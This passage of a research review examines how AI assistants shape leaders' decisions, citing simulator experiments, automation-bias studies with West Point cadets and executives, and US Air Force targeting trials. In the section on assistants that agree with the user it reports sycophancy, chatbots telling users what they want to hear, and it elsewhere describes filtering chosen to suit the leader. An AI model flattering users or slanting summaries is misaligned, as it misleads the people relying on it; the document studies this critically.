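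The law may have to deal with the same gap. Aghion and Tirole describe a view, popular among legal specialists at the time, that courts should consider real authority and hold directors or parent companies more liable when they oversee fewer activities. On that view, an overloaded leader would be less liable. This is easier to accept if a human subordinate, rather than a ranking program, made the decision in practice.

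If the organisation keeps the source material, software can provide a second opinion in seconds, where a human staff might need hours. It can summarise the same twenty reports again under a different instruction, such as to list only the evidence against the plan. The new summary could reveal that material in the first was chosen to suit the leader, but it comes from the same program and may repeat that program's errors. The leader also has to ask for it, whereas a deputy who has read the reports can object unprompted.

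How often a leader overrules an assistant is a weak measure of its influence. Aghion and Tirole considered measuring real authority by counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, but warned that a subordinate may not propose what he expects his boss to reject. If reversals are rare, the subordinate may be deciding everything, or he may have stopped proposing what he wants. With an AI filter, reversals may also be rare because the leader never sees the cases in which she would have disagreed.

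### Military command

Military writers have begun to apply similar reasoning to commanders. In the US Army War College monograph *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) argues that AI speeds up thinking and also redistributes it between people and machines. Staff used to assemble the picture of a battle by hand. When AI does much of the sorting and produces possible explanations, their job shifts towards interpreting the picture and judging risks. Commanders still choose, but the software shapes what they see and notice and how plausible they find it.

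In Pfaff's opening example, software flags an odd spacing between armoured vehicles that soldiers might have dismissed as routine. The soldiers suspect a feint, or an attempt to protect something valuable nearby, and direct the software to look for signs of either. A filter can thus widen a commander's view as well as narrow it. But the software has also determined which oddity the soldiers investigate.

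Pfaff's main concern is how a commander can know when to trust the output. Soldiers can check software's identification of a tank against the sensor data, but nobody can check in advance whether a recommended plan will work. Even the outcome may not show whether the advice was good, because a failed plan may have been the best one available. Trust then depends almost entirely on how well the output matches the commander's experience, which Pfaff warns can reinforce existing biases. This resembles selection fitted to the leader, except that the commander does the selecting by accepting whatever looks familiar. It could also make automation bias, which experiments have measured for other kinds of advice, harder to notice in planning.

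He proposes judging people, data and software together by how well they fit their surroundings, including whether they support plausible hypotheses and improve decisions through feedback. He also cites a 2024 Georgetown University report, according to which a fire support team in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used 20 people to do work that had required significantly more people during the Iraq War. This comparison measures staff size, not the quality of decisions. A smaller staff also leaves the commander fewer people to ask for a second opinion.

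Publications from NATO bodies put more emphasis on keeping people in charge. In *The JAPCC AI Handbook*, a guide for commanders from the NATO-accredited Joint Air Power Competence Centre, Chochtoulas and Nayyar (2026) write that AI's strength is supporting human decisions, not replacing them. In January 2026, NATO's Science and Technology Organization released a report on "meaningful human control" of military AI. The report explores how to balance human decision-making with increasing autonomy, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*.

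These are theoretical arguments, not measurements of what commanders do. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a rule that a human must decide protects the commander's formal authority but leaves her real authority uncertain. She could follow the rule and still approve the plan because the filter showed her only five reassuring reports out of twenty.

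## Simulator experiments on workload and awareness

A commander who sees only five reassuring reports can't tell what she is missing, but researchers can tell what people miss in a simulator because they decide what happens in it. They can give people the same task with and without automated help, and make the help fail on purpose, which nobody would allow in a working refinery. However, most participants are students, and the newer experiments described here mostly used assistants that worked correctly.

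### When the automation fails

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice by applying rules. When the system failed and people had to decide for themselves, those with low situation awareness took longer. How much awareness people lost depended largely on how much control they had kept while the system was working.

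Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone planning a route has to study the map and compare alternatives. If they are given a route instead, they can approve it after reading one line, and then have to start studying the map when the advice stops. This passivity can begin in the first minute, while the loss of skill that Bainbridge described takes weeks or months.

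In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) compared three aids, with increasing degrees of automation, to manual control of a supervisory task. With a working aid, people performed better and reported less workload. They also did better on a second task done at the same time, which suggests they had attention to spare.

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. More automation improved routine performance and, less clearly, lowered workload. It also reduced situation awareness and made people perform worse after the automation failed. These harms were most likely when the software chose an action instead of only analysing information.

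Reg's plant illustrates why that step matters. Suppose the software reports that the level in the surge tank has been rising for 12 minutes. To decide what to do, Reg needs to know what is feeding the tank and where the liquid could go. If the reported level is wrong, he may notice that the flows don't fit. Now suppose the software instead displays an instruction to open the drain valve. He can follow it without checking anything else, and he may not discover a mistake until after the valve opens. If the software then stops working, he has to find out the state of the plant before he can choose his next action.

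A measure of load may not reveal this danger. In an invented example, a supervisor handles 300 cases a month. She thinks for 40 seconds per case if her assistant only informs her and for 20 if it recommends an action, so the recommendations save her 100 minutes a month. The assistant fails once a month, and she takes 3 minutes to recover if it was only informing her and 8 if it was recommending actions. The recommendations still save her 95 minutes that month, but if a tank is due to overflow 5 minutes after the failure, she has time to prevent it only if the assistant was just informing her.

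Some assistants, such as those that rank alarms, fall between informing and recommending. (Designers have tried to keep people thinking by showing them the software's reasons, with mixed results.)

Researchers have also looked for a compromise between manual control and full automation. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes intermediate levels as a way to keep operators involved, and reports a test with thirty people. In the dissertation *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, thirty people controlled a simulated process while watching a gauge. The experiment compared five levels of automation, which differed in what the automation did, and varied how much of the time it ran, from none to all.

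People's workload and how well they watched the gauge depended mainly on the share of time under automation. The level of automation had little effect on either, but it mattered more than the share of time for situation awareness and performance on the main task. If this holds more generally, a supervisor's workload depends mostly on how long the assistant runs and her awareness mostly on what it does, so a reduction in one would not reliably indicate a change in the other.

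### More reports, but no faster decisions

An assistant that only provides information can also fail to help, because people may be unable to use the information. Twenty-four civilian employees of the US Army Research Laboratory played a command-and-control game in which they sent four units across a map to capture targets. A new target appeared every 15 seconds, and text messages reported its position. Each report had a 50% chance of being right, and wrong reports were off by one square. Players received one, five or nine reports on each target, depending on the round.

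The extra reports were useful in principle. If one report puts a target at C7 and another puts it at C9, it must be at C8. A program that perfectly combined the reports captured targets much faster with five or nine reports than with one. Human players averaged 19.1 seconds with one report and 21.1 seconds with either five or nine, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

All the reports were relevant, so Ackoff's remedy of filtering out irrelevant information would not have helped. The players lacked somebody to combine the reports. Software that combined the nine reports into one position would probably have passed Simon's test, since the players would have had less to read and a better answer.

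In a second experiment with 28 pairs of students, one student in each pair interpreted the intelligence reports and the other moved the units. In some pairs, both students could see all the information, while in others each saw only what their role needed. The pairs who saw everything were not significantly faster, and they rated their own awareness lower (3.04 against 3.32 on a four-point scale). They also trusted their partners less, perhaps because each could see the other's mistakes.

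The reports in this experiment came from two sources, one right 90% of the time and the other 10%. The screen labelled the sources correctly in one round, swapped the labels in another, so that the help itself was wrong, and showed no labels in a third.

| Labels on the sources | Mean time to capture a target (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Correct | 11.2 |
| None | 13.2 |
| Swapped | 17.0 |

Swapped labels were significantly worse than no labels. Compared with no labels, correct labels saved about 2.0 seconds and swapped labels added about 3.7. If those averages held and players never learned to distrust the labels, the labels would have to be correct in about 65% of rounds to be worth having. That figure would be higher wherever a slow response does more harm than a fast one does good. Students playing a game differ greatly from a military staff, but commanders also depend on other people's judgements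 about which sources are reliable, and an AI assistant that ranks sources would provide the same kind of judgement.

### An assistant for plant alarms

The experiment closest to Reg's situation is by Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*. They simulated a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and recruited 92 people to run it, mostly master's students in chemical engineering. The mean age was 25. The analysis covers 87 of them, in four groups with increasing amounts of help:

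- standard alarms and paper procedures
- the same, with software that filters out non-critical alarms
- the alarm filter, with the procedures on screen
- the alarm filter and on-screen procedures, with an AI assistant

The assistant detected a fault early, told the operator what the fault could lead to, and listed the recovery steps. These steps were similar to the written procedure but much shorter and adapted to the current situation. The operator still carried out each step.

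Everyone dealt with three faults. In the simplest, an automatic pressure controller failed and the operator had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In another, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup was slow to start. In the hardest, part of the cooling system failed and set off an alarm flood. The operator could not repair it from the control room and had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, until a colleague in the field was assumed to have fixed it.

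| Fault | Effect of adding the alarm filter | Effect of adding the AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure controller | Fewer alarms | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms, fewer procedures opened |
| Nitrogen supply | No significant change | Faster reaction and recovery, milder consequences |
| Cooling, with alarm flood | Fewer errors, reactor kept going longer | More alarms acknowledged, no other significant change |

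The AI assistant clearly helped with the two simpler faults. In the alarm flood, when a supervisor most needs help, it significantly affected only how many alarms people acknowledged. That could mean they were paying more attention or less. Amazu and colleagues treat many acknowledgements as a possible sign that an operator has not picked out the critical alarm.

By contrast, the plain alarm filter seemed to help most in the flood, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. Amazu and colleagues ran 31 statistical tests comparing the groups with and without the filter, so one or two would look significant by chance. They also report that the filter group made less accurate adjustments during the flood. The assistant's results on the simpler faults are much less likely to be due to chance.

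The AI assistant may still help in an alarm flood. That comparison had only 21 people in each group, so even if ten people had failed without the assistant and five with it, the difference would not have been statistically significant. Both groups also had the alarm filter, which may have prevented some of the errors that the assistant could have prevented.

With the simplest fault, operators who had the assistant opened fewer of the written procedures. This saves reading, but it may also leave them with less to check the assistant's advice against. In all three scenarios the fault was in the plant, so the results don't show whether operators would have noticed wrong steps on the screen.

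These group comparisons use the simulator's logs, which measure speed and results better than how loaded people felt. The logs also record how many plant screens each person opened, a rough sign of how much of the plant they checked. None of the tools changed that number significantly. The findings apply most directly to newly trained operators. A shift supervisor knows the plant better but also has to direct staff during a flood, which none of the participants had to do.

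### Watching vehicles and drones

People can feel more aware of a situation without knowing more about it. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, tested 18 postgraduate students and research staff at Cranfield University. Each participant watched one simulated self-driving vehicle or drone at a time. After about ten seconds, up to three other vehicles or drones converged on it, and the participant had to report how many there were, where they came from and in what order.

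Participants did this with four camera views, with a vest that vibrated at a spot matching each hazard's position, or with both. When they had only the vest, the screens were off. The vest works like a very strict filter, passing on where each hazard is and almost nothing else, though it is not an AI assistant.

The vest raised people's ratings of their own awareness, with or without the screens. Workload on NASA-TLX did not differ significantly between the three arrangements, though it was clearly higher for the drone than for the ground vehicle. Wang and colleagues conclude that the vest improved awareness without adding workload. However, the experiment was too small to be sure about workload, because it had less than a 40% chance of detecting a difference of the size observed.

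The awareness result is stranger. People who could see nothing rated their awareness higher than people with four camera views. The explanation lies partly in the questionnaire, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique. It has ten items, each rated from 1 to 10, in three groups. "Understanding" covers the information a person has and their familiarity with the situation. "Supply" covers the attention they can give, and "demand" covers how unstable, complex and variable the situation seems. The score is:

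awareness = understanding + supply − demand

The published averages for the drone show where the vest's advantage came from:

| Part of the score | Screens only | Vest only | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding (3 items) | 12.90 | 14.85 | +1.95 |
| Supply (4 items) | 20.36 | 20.68 | +0.32 |
| Demand (3 items, subtracted) | −17.28 | −14.01 | +3.27 |
| **Awareness** | **15.98** | **21.52** | **+5.54** |

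Almost 60% of the gain came from people finding the situation less demanding, which is closer to lower load than to better knowledge. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in understanding between the vest alone and the screens alone, though understanding improved significantly with both. The situation may have seemed simpler to people who wore only the vest because most of it was hidden from them.

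A leader who reads only filtered reports might rate her awareness highly for the same reason. The participants' spoken reports could have shown who knew more, but Wang and colleagues did not analyse how accurate those reports were. They also did not make the vest fail. A test in which it did not signal one hazard would provide much better evidence of whether somebody could safely rely on it.

Saha, Jagadeesha and colleagues (2026) tested an actual AI assistant in *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response*. The assistant uses a vision-language model, which interprets both images and text, to help someone direct a drone that looks for casualties after a disaster. They argue that tools which only give advice can add to an operator's burden, because the operator must still turn the advice into coordinated action. Their design therefore lets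 the assistant help plan and assign tasks, while a human section chief gives the final orders.

Seven people monitored a simulated mission with the normal screens, and again with the assistant interpreting events and suggesting what to do. The task lasted about five minutes. On a scale from 1 to 5, mean mental demand fell from 2.29 to 1.43, effort from 2.43 to 1.43 and frustration from 2.86 to 1.86.

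This is weak evidence that the assistant reduces load in a disaster. The drop in mental demand totals six points across seven people, and Saha and colleagues, who designed the system, report it without a significance test and advise caution. It is unclear from the description whether everyone did the task without the assistant first. If they did, practice alone could explain some of the change. Average ratings were low even without the assistant, so the task doesn't seem to have overloaded most people.

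Saha and colleagues used only three of the six NASA-TLX scales. They left out time pressure because they considered it the same in both conditions, but an assistant that sends prompts could easily change how rushed a person feels. They also did not measure awareness. Participants rated their trust in the assistant at an average of 4.64 out of 5, which is not surprising because they used it for only five minutes and it never gave wrong advice. The experiment therefore does not show whether people would still trust the assistant when its advice was wrong, which an incident commander would need to know.

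### Load in conversations with an AI assistant

Supervising vehicles and alarms has little in common with the reading and writing that fill a senior manager's day. In *Precision Proactivity*, Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to this work, though not in a simulator. They paid 34 finance professionals to value a fictional tyre manufacturer with the help of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and gave each person up to ten hours. Experts then graded the reports on 101 parts of the task.

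Lepine and colleagues estimated load from the transcripts to avoid interrupting the work with questionnaires. They separated the difficulty of the task itself ("intrinsic" load) from avoidable effort caused by a badly organised conversation ("extraneous" load). They estimated extraneous load by comparing the parts of the task that a person asked about with the parts that the answer covered. For example, someone who asks how to project a firm's cash flow and gets advice on choosing comparable companies has to work out whether the advice matters and then return to the question. A simple topic check would miss this mismatch because both subjects belong to valuation.

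The grades ran from 0 to 5. When people used more of the AI's material in their reports, the grade for that part of the work tended to be higher, by about 0.35 points per standard deviation of use. Each additional standard deviation of avoidable load was associated with a grade about 0.47 points lower, an effect around three times the size of that for task difficulty. On these estimates, an answer that raised both use and avoidable load by one standard deviation would slightly lower the grade.

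Of the conversation features that Lepine and colleagues examined, task switching had the clearest link with poor grades. This includes the assistant bringing up parts of the job that nobody asked about. The answers were also long, averaging 404 words, compared with 34 for the prompts. But the finding concerns changes of subject more than length, and a long answer that stays on the question would not count as a switch.

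The assistant may not be the main source of the avoidable load. Lepine and colleagues found that the load in a person's prompt was related to the load in their previous one, but found no reliable effect of the assistant's answer on the next prompt. Confused prompts were followed by slightly more confused answers. A person who has lost track of the valuation may both ask scattered questions and write a poor report, in which case the conversation would be a symptom of the problem. The study did not assign people to tidy or untidy conversations, so the data can't show whether untidy conversations lead to poor reports.

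In the less experienced half of the group, avoidable load was strongly linked to lower grades. In the more experienced half, the link was about a third as strong and could have been due to chance. This is mildly encouraging for senior people, who may be better at ignoring what they don't need. But the participants were writing their own reports, whereas a leader usually reads somebody else's and knows less of the detail.

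Everyone in the study had the assistant, so the results can't show whether AI saved them effort overall. The study also measured load without asking participants how loaded they felt. Its most useful suggestion for designers is that an assistant shouldn't raise new subjects in the middle of a task, which would be easy to test in a proper experiment.

### From the simulator to the job

Simulators are best at establishing cause and effect. The same players did the task with correct labels and with swapped ones, so the swapped labels caused the slowdown. In a real command post, a commander with unreliable intelligence may also have a harder mission and less experienced staff. No analysis could fully separate these influences, and swapping the labels there as an experiment would be unethical.

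Rare errors are hard to reproduce realistically in a simulator. Suppose an assistant makes 20 recommendations a day and is wrong once in 1,000. A supervisor will then meet an error about once every 50 working days. A laboratory session with 20 recommendations would have only a 2% chance of including one, so researchers have to make errors far more common than they are at work. Participants who have met two errors in an hour will look out for a third, but a supervisor who hasn't met one for ten weeks has little reason to. Such experiments may therefore underestimate how unprepared supervisors are for an error at work, though a real supervisor also has training, and colleagues who may catch the error.

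Short sessions also miss slower effects. Participants spent up to two hours in Wang and colleagues' study and five minutes on Saha and colleagues' task. Nobody loses a skill in that time or gets used to approving recommendations without reading them. Researchers would have to observe people for months to test Bainbridge's prediction about lost practice. The benefits may also grow over time as people learn which of an assistant's suggestions are worth checking.

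The lack of real stakes could bias the results in either direction. A student has little to lose by accepting bad advice, so may check it less than a supervisor whose colleagues could be killed. But fear also takes up attention, and a student who handles a simulated alarm flood calmly might not do so next to a real reactor.

Senior people are missing from nearly all of this research. A chief executive can ask a deputy to check a summary, postpone the decision or hand it to somebody else, but participants in the simulators can do none of these. A player who sends a unit to the wrong square also finds out within seconds, whereas a chief executive may have forgotten what the assistant told her by the time she learns how her decision turned out.

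## Experiments on following an assistant's advice

The assistants in those simulators mostly gave correct advice, so the results show little about what people do with bad advice. Other researchers have deliberately made the advice wrong while letting participants see the evidence they needed to catch the mistake.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, ran an early experiment of this kind with a simulated flight task and 80 student volunteers. Half had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, and half had only the instruments. The students without the computer did better. Those with it missed events that it failed to report, and took wrong actions that it recommended although the instruments contradicted it. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer*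 (2000), their response rate was far below that of the students without the computer.

Following a wrong recommendation and missing an event the computer failed to report both count as automation bias, but a missed event is harder to prevent. A supervisor can check a recommendation against the instruments before she acts on it. She can catch an unreported event only by watching everything the computer monitors for her, and the computer was supposed to take over that work.

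An imperfect aid can still be worth having. Suppose a supervisor working alone catches 95% of faults. With an aid, she catches every fault it reports but only 60% of those it misses. In this invented example, she catches more faults overall with the aid if it reports more than 87.5% of them. But she is much worse at catching the faults the aid misses, and her overall catch rate doesn't show this.

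### Cadets identify aircraft

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets, who will soon be leaders, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education. This comparison group came from a survey of 9,000 adults that Horowitz and Kahn ran in 2022 and published in 2024.

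Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. They had a guide to three features: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, each person did five easier rounds and then five harder ones. They had 10 or 7 seconds to judge each aircraft, and their view of it was obscured. In the hardest rounds, they could not see one of the three features.

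After giving a first answer, the participant usually received a recommendation from a supposed team member and could then keep or change the answer. Three things about the recommendation varied at random:

- whether it came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst
- whether this adviser had gone through extensive testing and training or was still being tested
- whether the advice was correct

In one condition out of nine, no advice arrived and the first answer stood.

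Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the guide.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not switch to a correct answer on the AI's advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

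The 1,592 rounds behind these percentages seem to include correct advice as well as wrong advice, because 702 people with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, would give about 1,560. The percentages therefore probably understate how often people follow wrong advice when they receive it. Kahn and colleagues also estimated the rate for rounds with wrong advice alone, adjusting for some differences between the groups, and found 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets. These figures are more useful to a commander who wants to know what happens when the software is wrong.

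The 45% figure is more misleading. The advice was correct in about half of the rounds, so 45% of all rounds is about 90% of the rounds with correct advice. The count probably includes everyone who kept their first answer, even if it already matched the advice. For example, if 80 of 100 people already agree with correct advice and 10 of the other 20 switch to it, 90 people have kept their first answer, but only 10 have rejected the advice.

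Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. The counts can't support this if they include people who agreed with the advice from the start. (The paper does acknowledge that the measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.)

Kahn and colleagues also describe the cadets as better calibrated, meaning their trust more closely matched the reliability of the advice. One reason is that cadets switched answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while this made almost no difference to the public. Trusting a tested adviser more is generally sensible, but in this experiment the adviser described as tested was no more likely to be right. The cadets also changed fewer answers overall, in 14% of the rounds with advice compared with 23% for the public. Someone who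 never changes an answer avoids following wrong advice but also misses the benefit of good advice.

### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that training at West Point may explain the difference, though they say they can't prove it. The academy teaches all cadets about military technology and decision-making, and how to work with AI. But West Point also selects its students, and they chose a military career, so they may already have been more careful when they arrived. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 completed the survey, for a tiny amount of course credit, and those who didn't may have been less careful.

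The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% right in the practice rounds. The public got 52%, hardly better than guessing between two answers. The statistical model adjusts for this difference and for age, sex, attitudes to AI and AI background, but not for country. After these adjustments, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 61% lower than the public's. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 81% lower.

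In the same model, AI background, which combines knowledge, familiarity and experience, did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. This gives little support to the idea that knowing about AI protects people, though a straight-line model could miss a more complicated relationship. In the full sample of 9,000 adults, Horowitz and Kahn found a pattern resembling the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little overestimate how much they know. If that pattern holds, a short course on AI could make some people more prone to automation bias.

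Another problem is that the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become far more widespread. The experiment measures how people respond to advice from an "AI algorithm", and anyone who has used a chatbot for a year has probably seen it make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap doesn't matter much, because comparing aircraft shapes requires no knowledge of technology and the average person still knows little about AI. But they also attribute some of the cadets' higher scores on AI background to the later date.

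Testing a new public sample and a new group of cadets at the same time would remove the time gap. Testing the same cadets when they arrive and again before they graduate would help separate the effects of training from those of selection.

The experiment could not test whether people overlook an aircraft when the software fails to flag it, because every question was about an aircraft already on the screen. In the rounds without advice, participants gave one answer and could not revise it. A military system that fails to flag an approaching aircraft could therefore mislead cadets more often than these results suggest.

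The advice was also wrong far more often than it would be at work, which may have kept people alert, as in the simulators. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which Lyell and Coiera found that people make more automation bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

### Advice and confidence

Leaders often ask for advice about the future, which they can't check against a guide as the cadets could. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes an experiment, published in Harvard Business Review, in which more than 300 managers and executives looked at a recent chart of Nvidia's share price and privately forecast the price one month later. Some then consulted ChatGPT, while others discussed the question with peers. The ChatGPT group made less accurate predictions and was more optimistic and more overconfident.

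Experiments with real executives are rare, but this one provides little evidence about accuracy because it used one share and one month. If Nvidia's price had jumped that month, the more optimistic forecasts could have been more accurate. The effect on optimism is more informative and has a plausible cause. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found that language models expect past trends in share returns to continue more than they actually do. The models' forecasts were also too optimistic, and their confidence intervals were too narrow. Nvidia's price had risen sharply, so a chatbot with these biases would tend to push an executive's forecast upwards. Peers may also have restrained each other's enthusiasm, in which case some of the difference is a benefit of discussion rather than a harm from ChatGPT.

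Advice can also lead people to answer when they would otherwise have admitted that they didn't know. IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* describes a preprint in which participants could answer or decline six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The questions were chosen because the AI model used in the study almost always got them wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%.

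According to Valerio Capraro, one of the researchers, 27.5% of answers across the experiments were correct without AI and 9.2% with it, while confidence rose by a factor of 2.5. People still declined less often when they received advice they hadn't asked for. Small financial rewards and penalties made them more cautious but did not remove the effect.

The experiment used questions the AI got wrong, so it didn't measure how often AI advice helps. The drop in "I don't know" answers matters more for leaders. A plant manager who says she doesn't know whether a unit is safe will usually order another test or keep it shut down for an hour. If an assistant gives her an answer, she may restart the unit instead. A study that makes everyone choose between two answers, as the aircraft task did, can't detect this change.

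### Assistants that agree with the user

An assistant can also raise a leader's confidence by agreeing with her. Researchers call chatbots' tendency to tell users what they want to hear "sycophancy".

A made-up example shows why agreement can mislead. A director thinks there is a 60% chance that a supplier is reliable, and asks an assistant whether it is. If the assistant would say "yes" 80% of the time when the supplier is reliable and 20% of the time when it isn't, a "yes" multiplies her odds by 4 and raises her estimate to 86%. But suppose her opinion influences the assistant's answer, so that it would say "yes" 90% of the time when the supplier is reliable and 80% of the time when it isn't. A "yes" then multiplies her odds by only 1.125, and her estimate should rise to 63%. If she assumes the assistant's answer is independent of her opinion, she will still raise her estimate to 86% and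 be far too confident.

In two user studies, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary assistant with an objective version and two versions that agreed with the user to different degrees. Participants rated the objective assistant lower on respect than all the others, with an average of 3.66 compared with 4.47 for the most agreeable version. Ratings of the ordinary assistant did not differ significantly from those of either agreeable version.

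People who talked to the objective assistant also shifted about 0.36 points further towards disagreeing with the statement under discussion than people who talked to the ordinary one. But the assistant's style made no significant difference to confidence, which rose by an average of 0.38 on a five-point scale. Discussions averaged only 3.4 exchanges. Explaining an opinion to any chatbot for a few minutes may be enough to make people surer of it, so telling an assistant to be objective may not prevent overconfidence.

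The ratings suggest that if organisations choose assistants by asking users which they like, they may end up with the version that challenges leaders least. The experiments don't show what happens over months of use. A leader who has often seen an assistant's objections turn out to be right might come to respect it more.

### Whether a person and an AI do better together

Following advice is the right choice if the adviser is better than the person deciding. The usual benchmark is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people alone outperformed the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. It also tended to fall short of the better of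 the two on tasks that involved making decisions, but did better on tasks that involved creating something.

Some arithmetic shows why beating the better of the two is hard. Suppose a question has two possible answers. An AI is right 80% of the time, a manager is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent:

| | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Both right | 48% |
| Only the AI right | 32% |
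| Only the manager right | 12% |
| Both wrong | 8% |

If the manager always follows the AI, she is right 80% of the time. In every 100 cases, they disagree on 44, and the AI is right in 32 of those. To do better than the AI, she must pick the right answer in more than 73% of their disagreements. If she chooses at random between her own answer and the AI's, she will be right only 70% of the time. That is still better than working alone, which matches the general pattern in the review.

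A recent forecasting contest showed a similar gap in skill. Tech Times' *AI Predicts Startup Success Better Than Expert Panels* (2026) describes a working paper on 30 technology ventures that were raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site. AI models, 346 experienced managers and three investors with MBAs predicted which of two ventures would raise more. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, ordered nearly four out of five pairs correctly, while the best human forecasters ordered about three out of five correctly. When the researchers combined human and AI predictions, the results were less accurate than the AI's predictions alone.

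Felipe Csaszar, the lead author, calls this the "Augmentation Trap" and says that including a human lowers performance. That is too general, because the effect of combining forecasts depends on how much weight each one gets. If two forecasters are unbiased and make independent errors, a plain average of their forecasts beats the better forecaster only when the weaker one's mean squared error is less than three times as large. When it is larger, giving the weaker forecaster less weight could still make the combined forecast more accurate than the better forecaster's alone.

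The researchers also combined the forecasts themselves, so the result does not show how well managers use advice. A manager who sees the AI's forecast may know something it left out, such as a lawsuit against the founder. Raising money on Kickstarter is also a narrow form of success, with a clear result that arrives quickly. The results of many strategic decisions are unclear and slow to arrive, so it is harder to find out whether the leader or the AI is the better judge.

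### Battle plans in under a minute

An assistant can offer a leader many options instead of one answer. The US Air Force has tested this in two-week trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Nearly all the figures from these trials come from the Air Force and its officers, who have an interest in showing that the tools work.

In the second trial, in the summer of 2025, teams matched weapons and aircraft to targets. Major General Robert Claude, who took part, described it in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The algorithm produced ten possible plans in roughly eight seconds, while human operators took 16 minutes to produce three. But the algorithm's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, it might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. Claude blamed the flaws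 partly on the short preparation time and expected people to keep checking the plans for the foreseeable future.

The US Department of War gave a more favourable account of the same trial. Two companies' systems each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy "on par with human performance". That is about 300 solutions per problem, which would take an officer five hours to check at one minute each. Claude's ten plans would take 20 minutes to check at two minutes each, longer than the operators spent creating their three. In practice nobody would check every option, so the software would have to rank them and the officer would choose from the few at the top.

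*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an article from an Air Force public affairs office, reports that in the third trial, held in September 2025, software generated plans in under a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes. It reports that 97% of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people made.

This compares the best software with typical human performance, although seven teams took part. Henley doesn't say how many plans there were, who judged them, or whether the judges knew which ones came from software. The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff added it by hand as airfield closures or delays. The software may therefore not have faced the kind of problem Claude described.

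The figures also measure the plans, not the commander's final decision. More good options can help her only if she has the ability and time to recognise one. A useful trial would give the same problems to commanders with and without the software, then have judges rate the chosen plans without knowing how the plans were made.

Henley reports that operators were sceptical at first but came to trust the software. One called some of its output "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the development effort, said that his team observed no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output. The trial therefore could not test whether the operators' new trust would lead them to accept a false plan. In contrast, The War Zone mentions an earlier test in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help, because he was convinced that it would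 endanger him.

Later trials have added little detail. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) reports that after a larger experiment in May 2026, Ohlund again described a significant acceleration in decision-making but said the data analysis was still under way. Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* covers a more recent trial that did measure workload. Elizabeth Frost, who led the trial for the Air Force Research Laboratory, said that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's cognitive resources. The article gives no workload figures, so it is unclear how much the software reduced load, if at all.

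### Whether load itself increases automation bias

There is better evidence that load affects whether people miss events than whether they follow wrong recommendations. Busy people may still follow bad advice more often, because they have less time to check it.

Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviews experiments on both. It reports that complacency, which here means poor monitoring of automation, occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automation for their attention. Complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it. This applies directly to a shift supervisor who directs staff while software monitors the plant. But a supervisor who is too busy to look at a gauge is in a different position from one who sees both the gauge and a recommendation that contradicts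 it.

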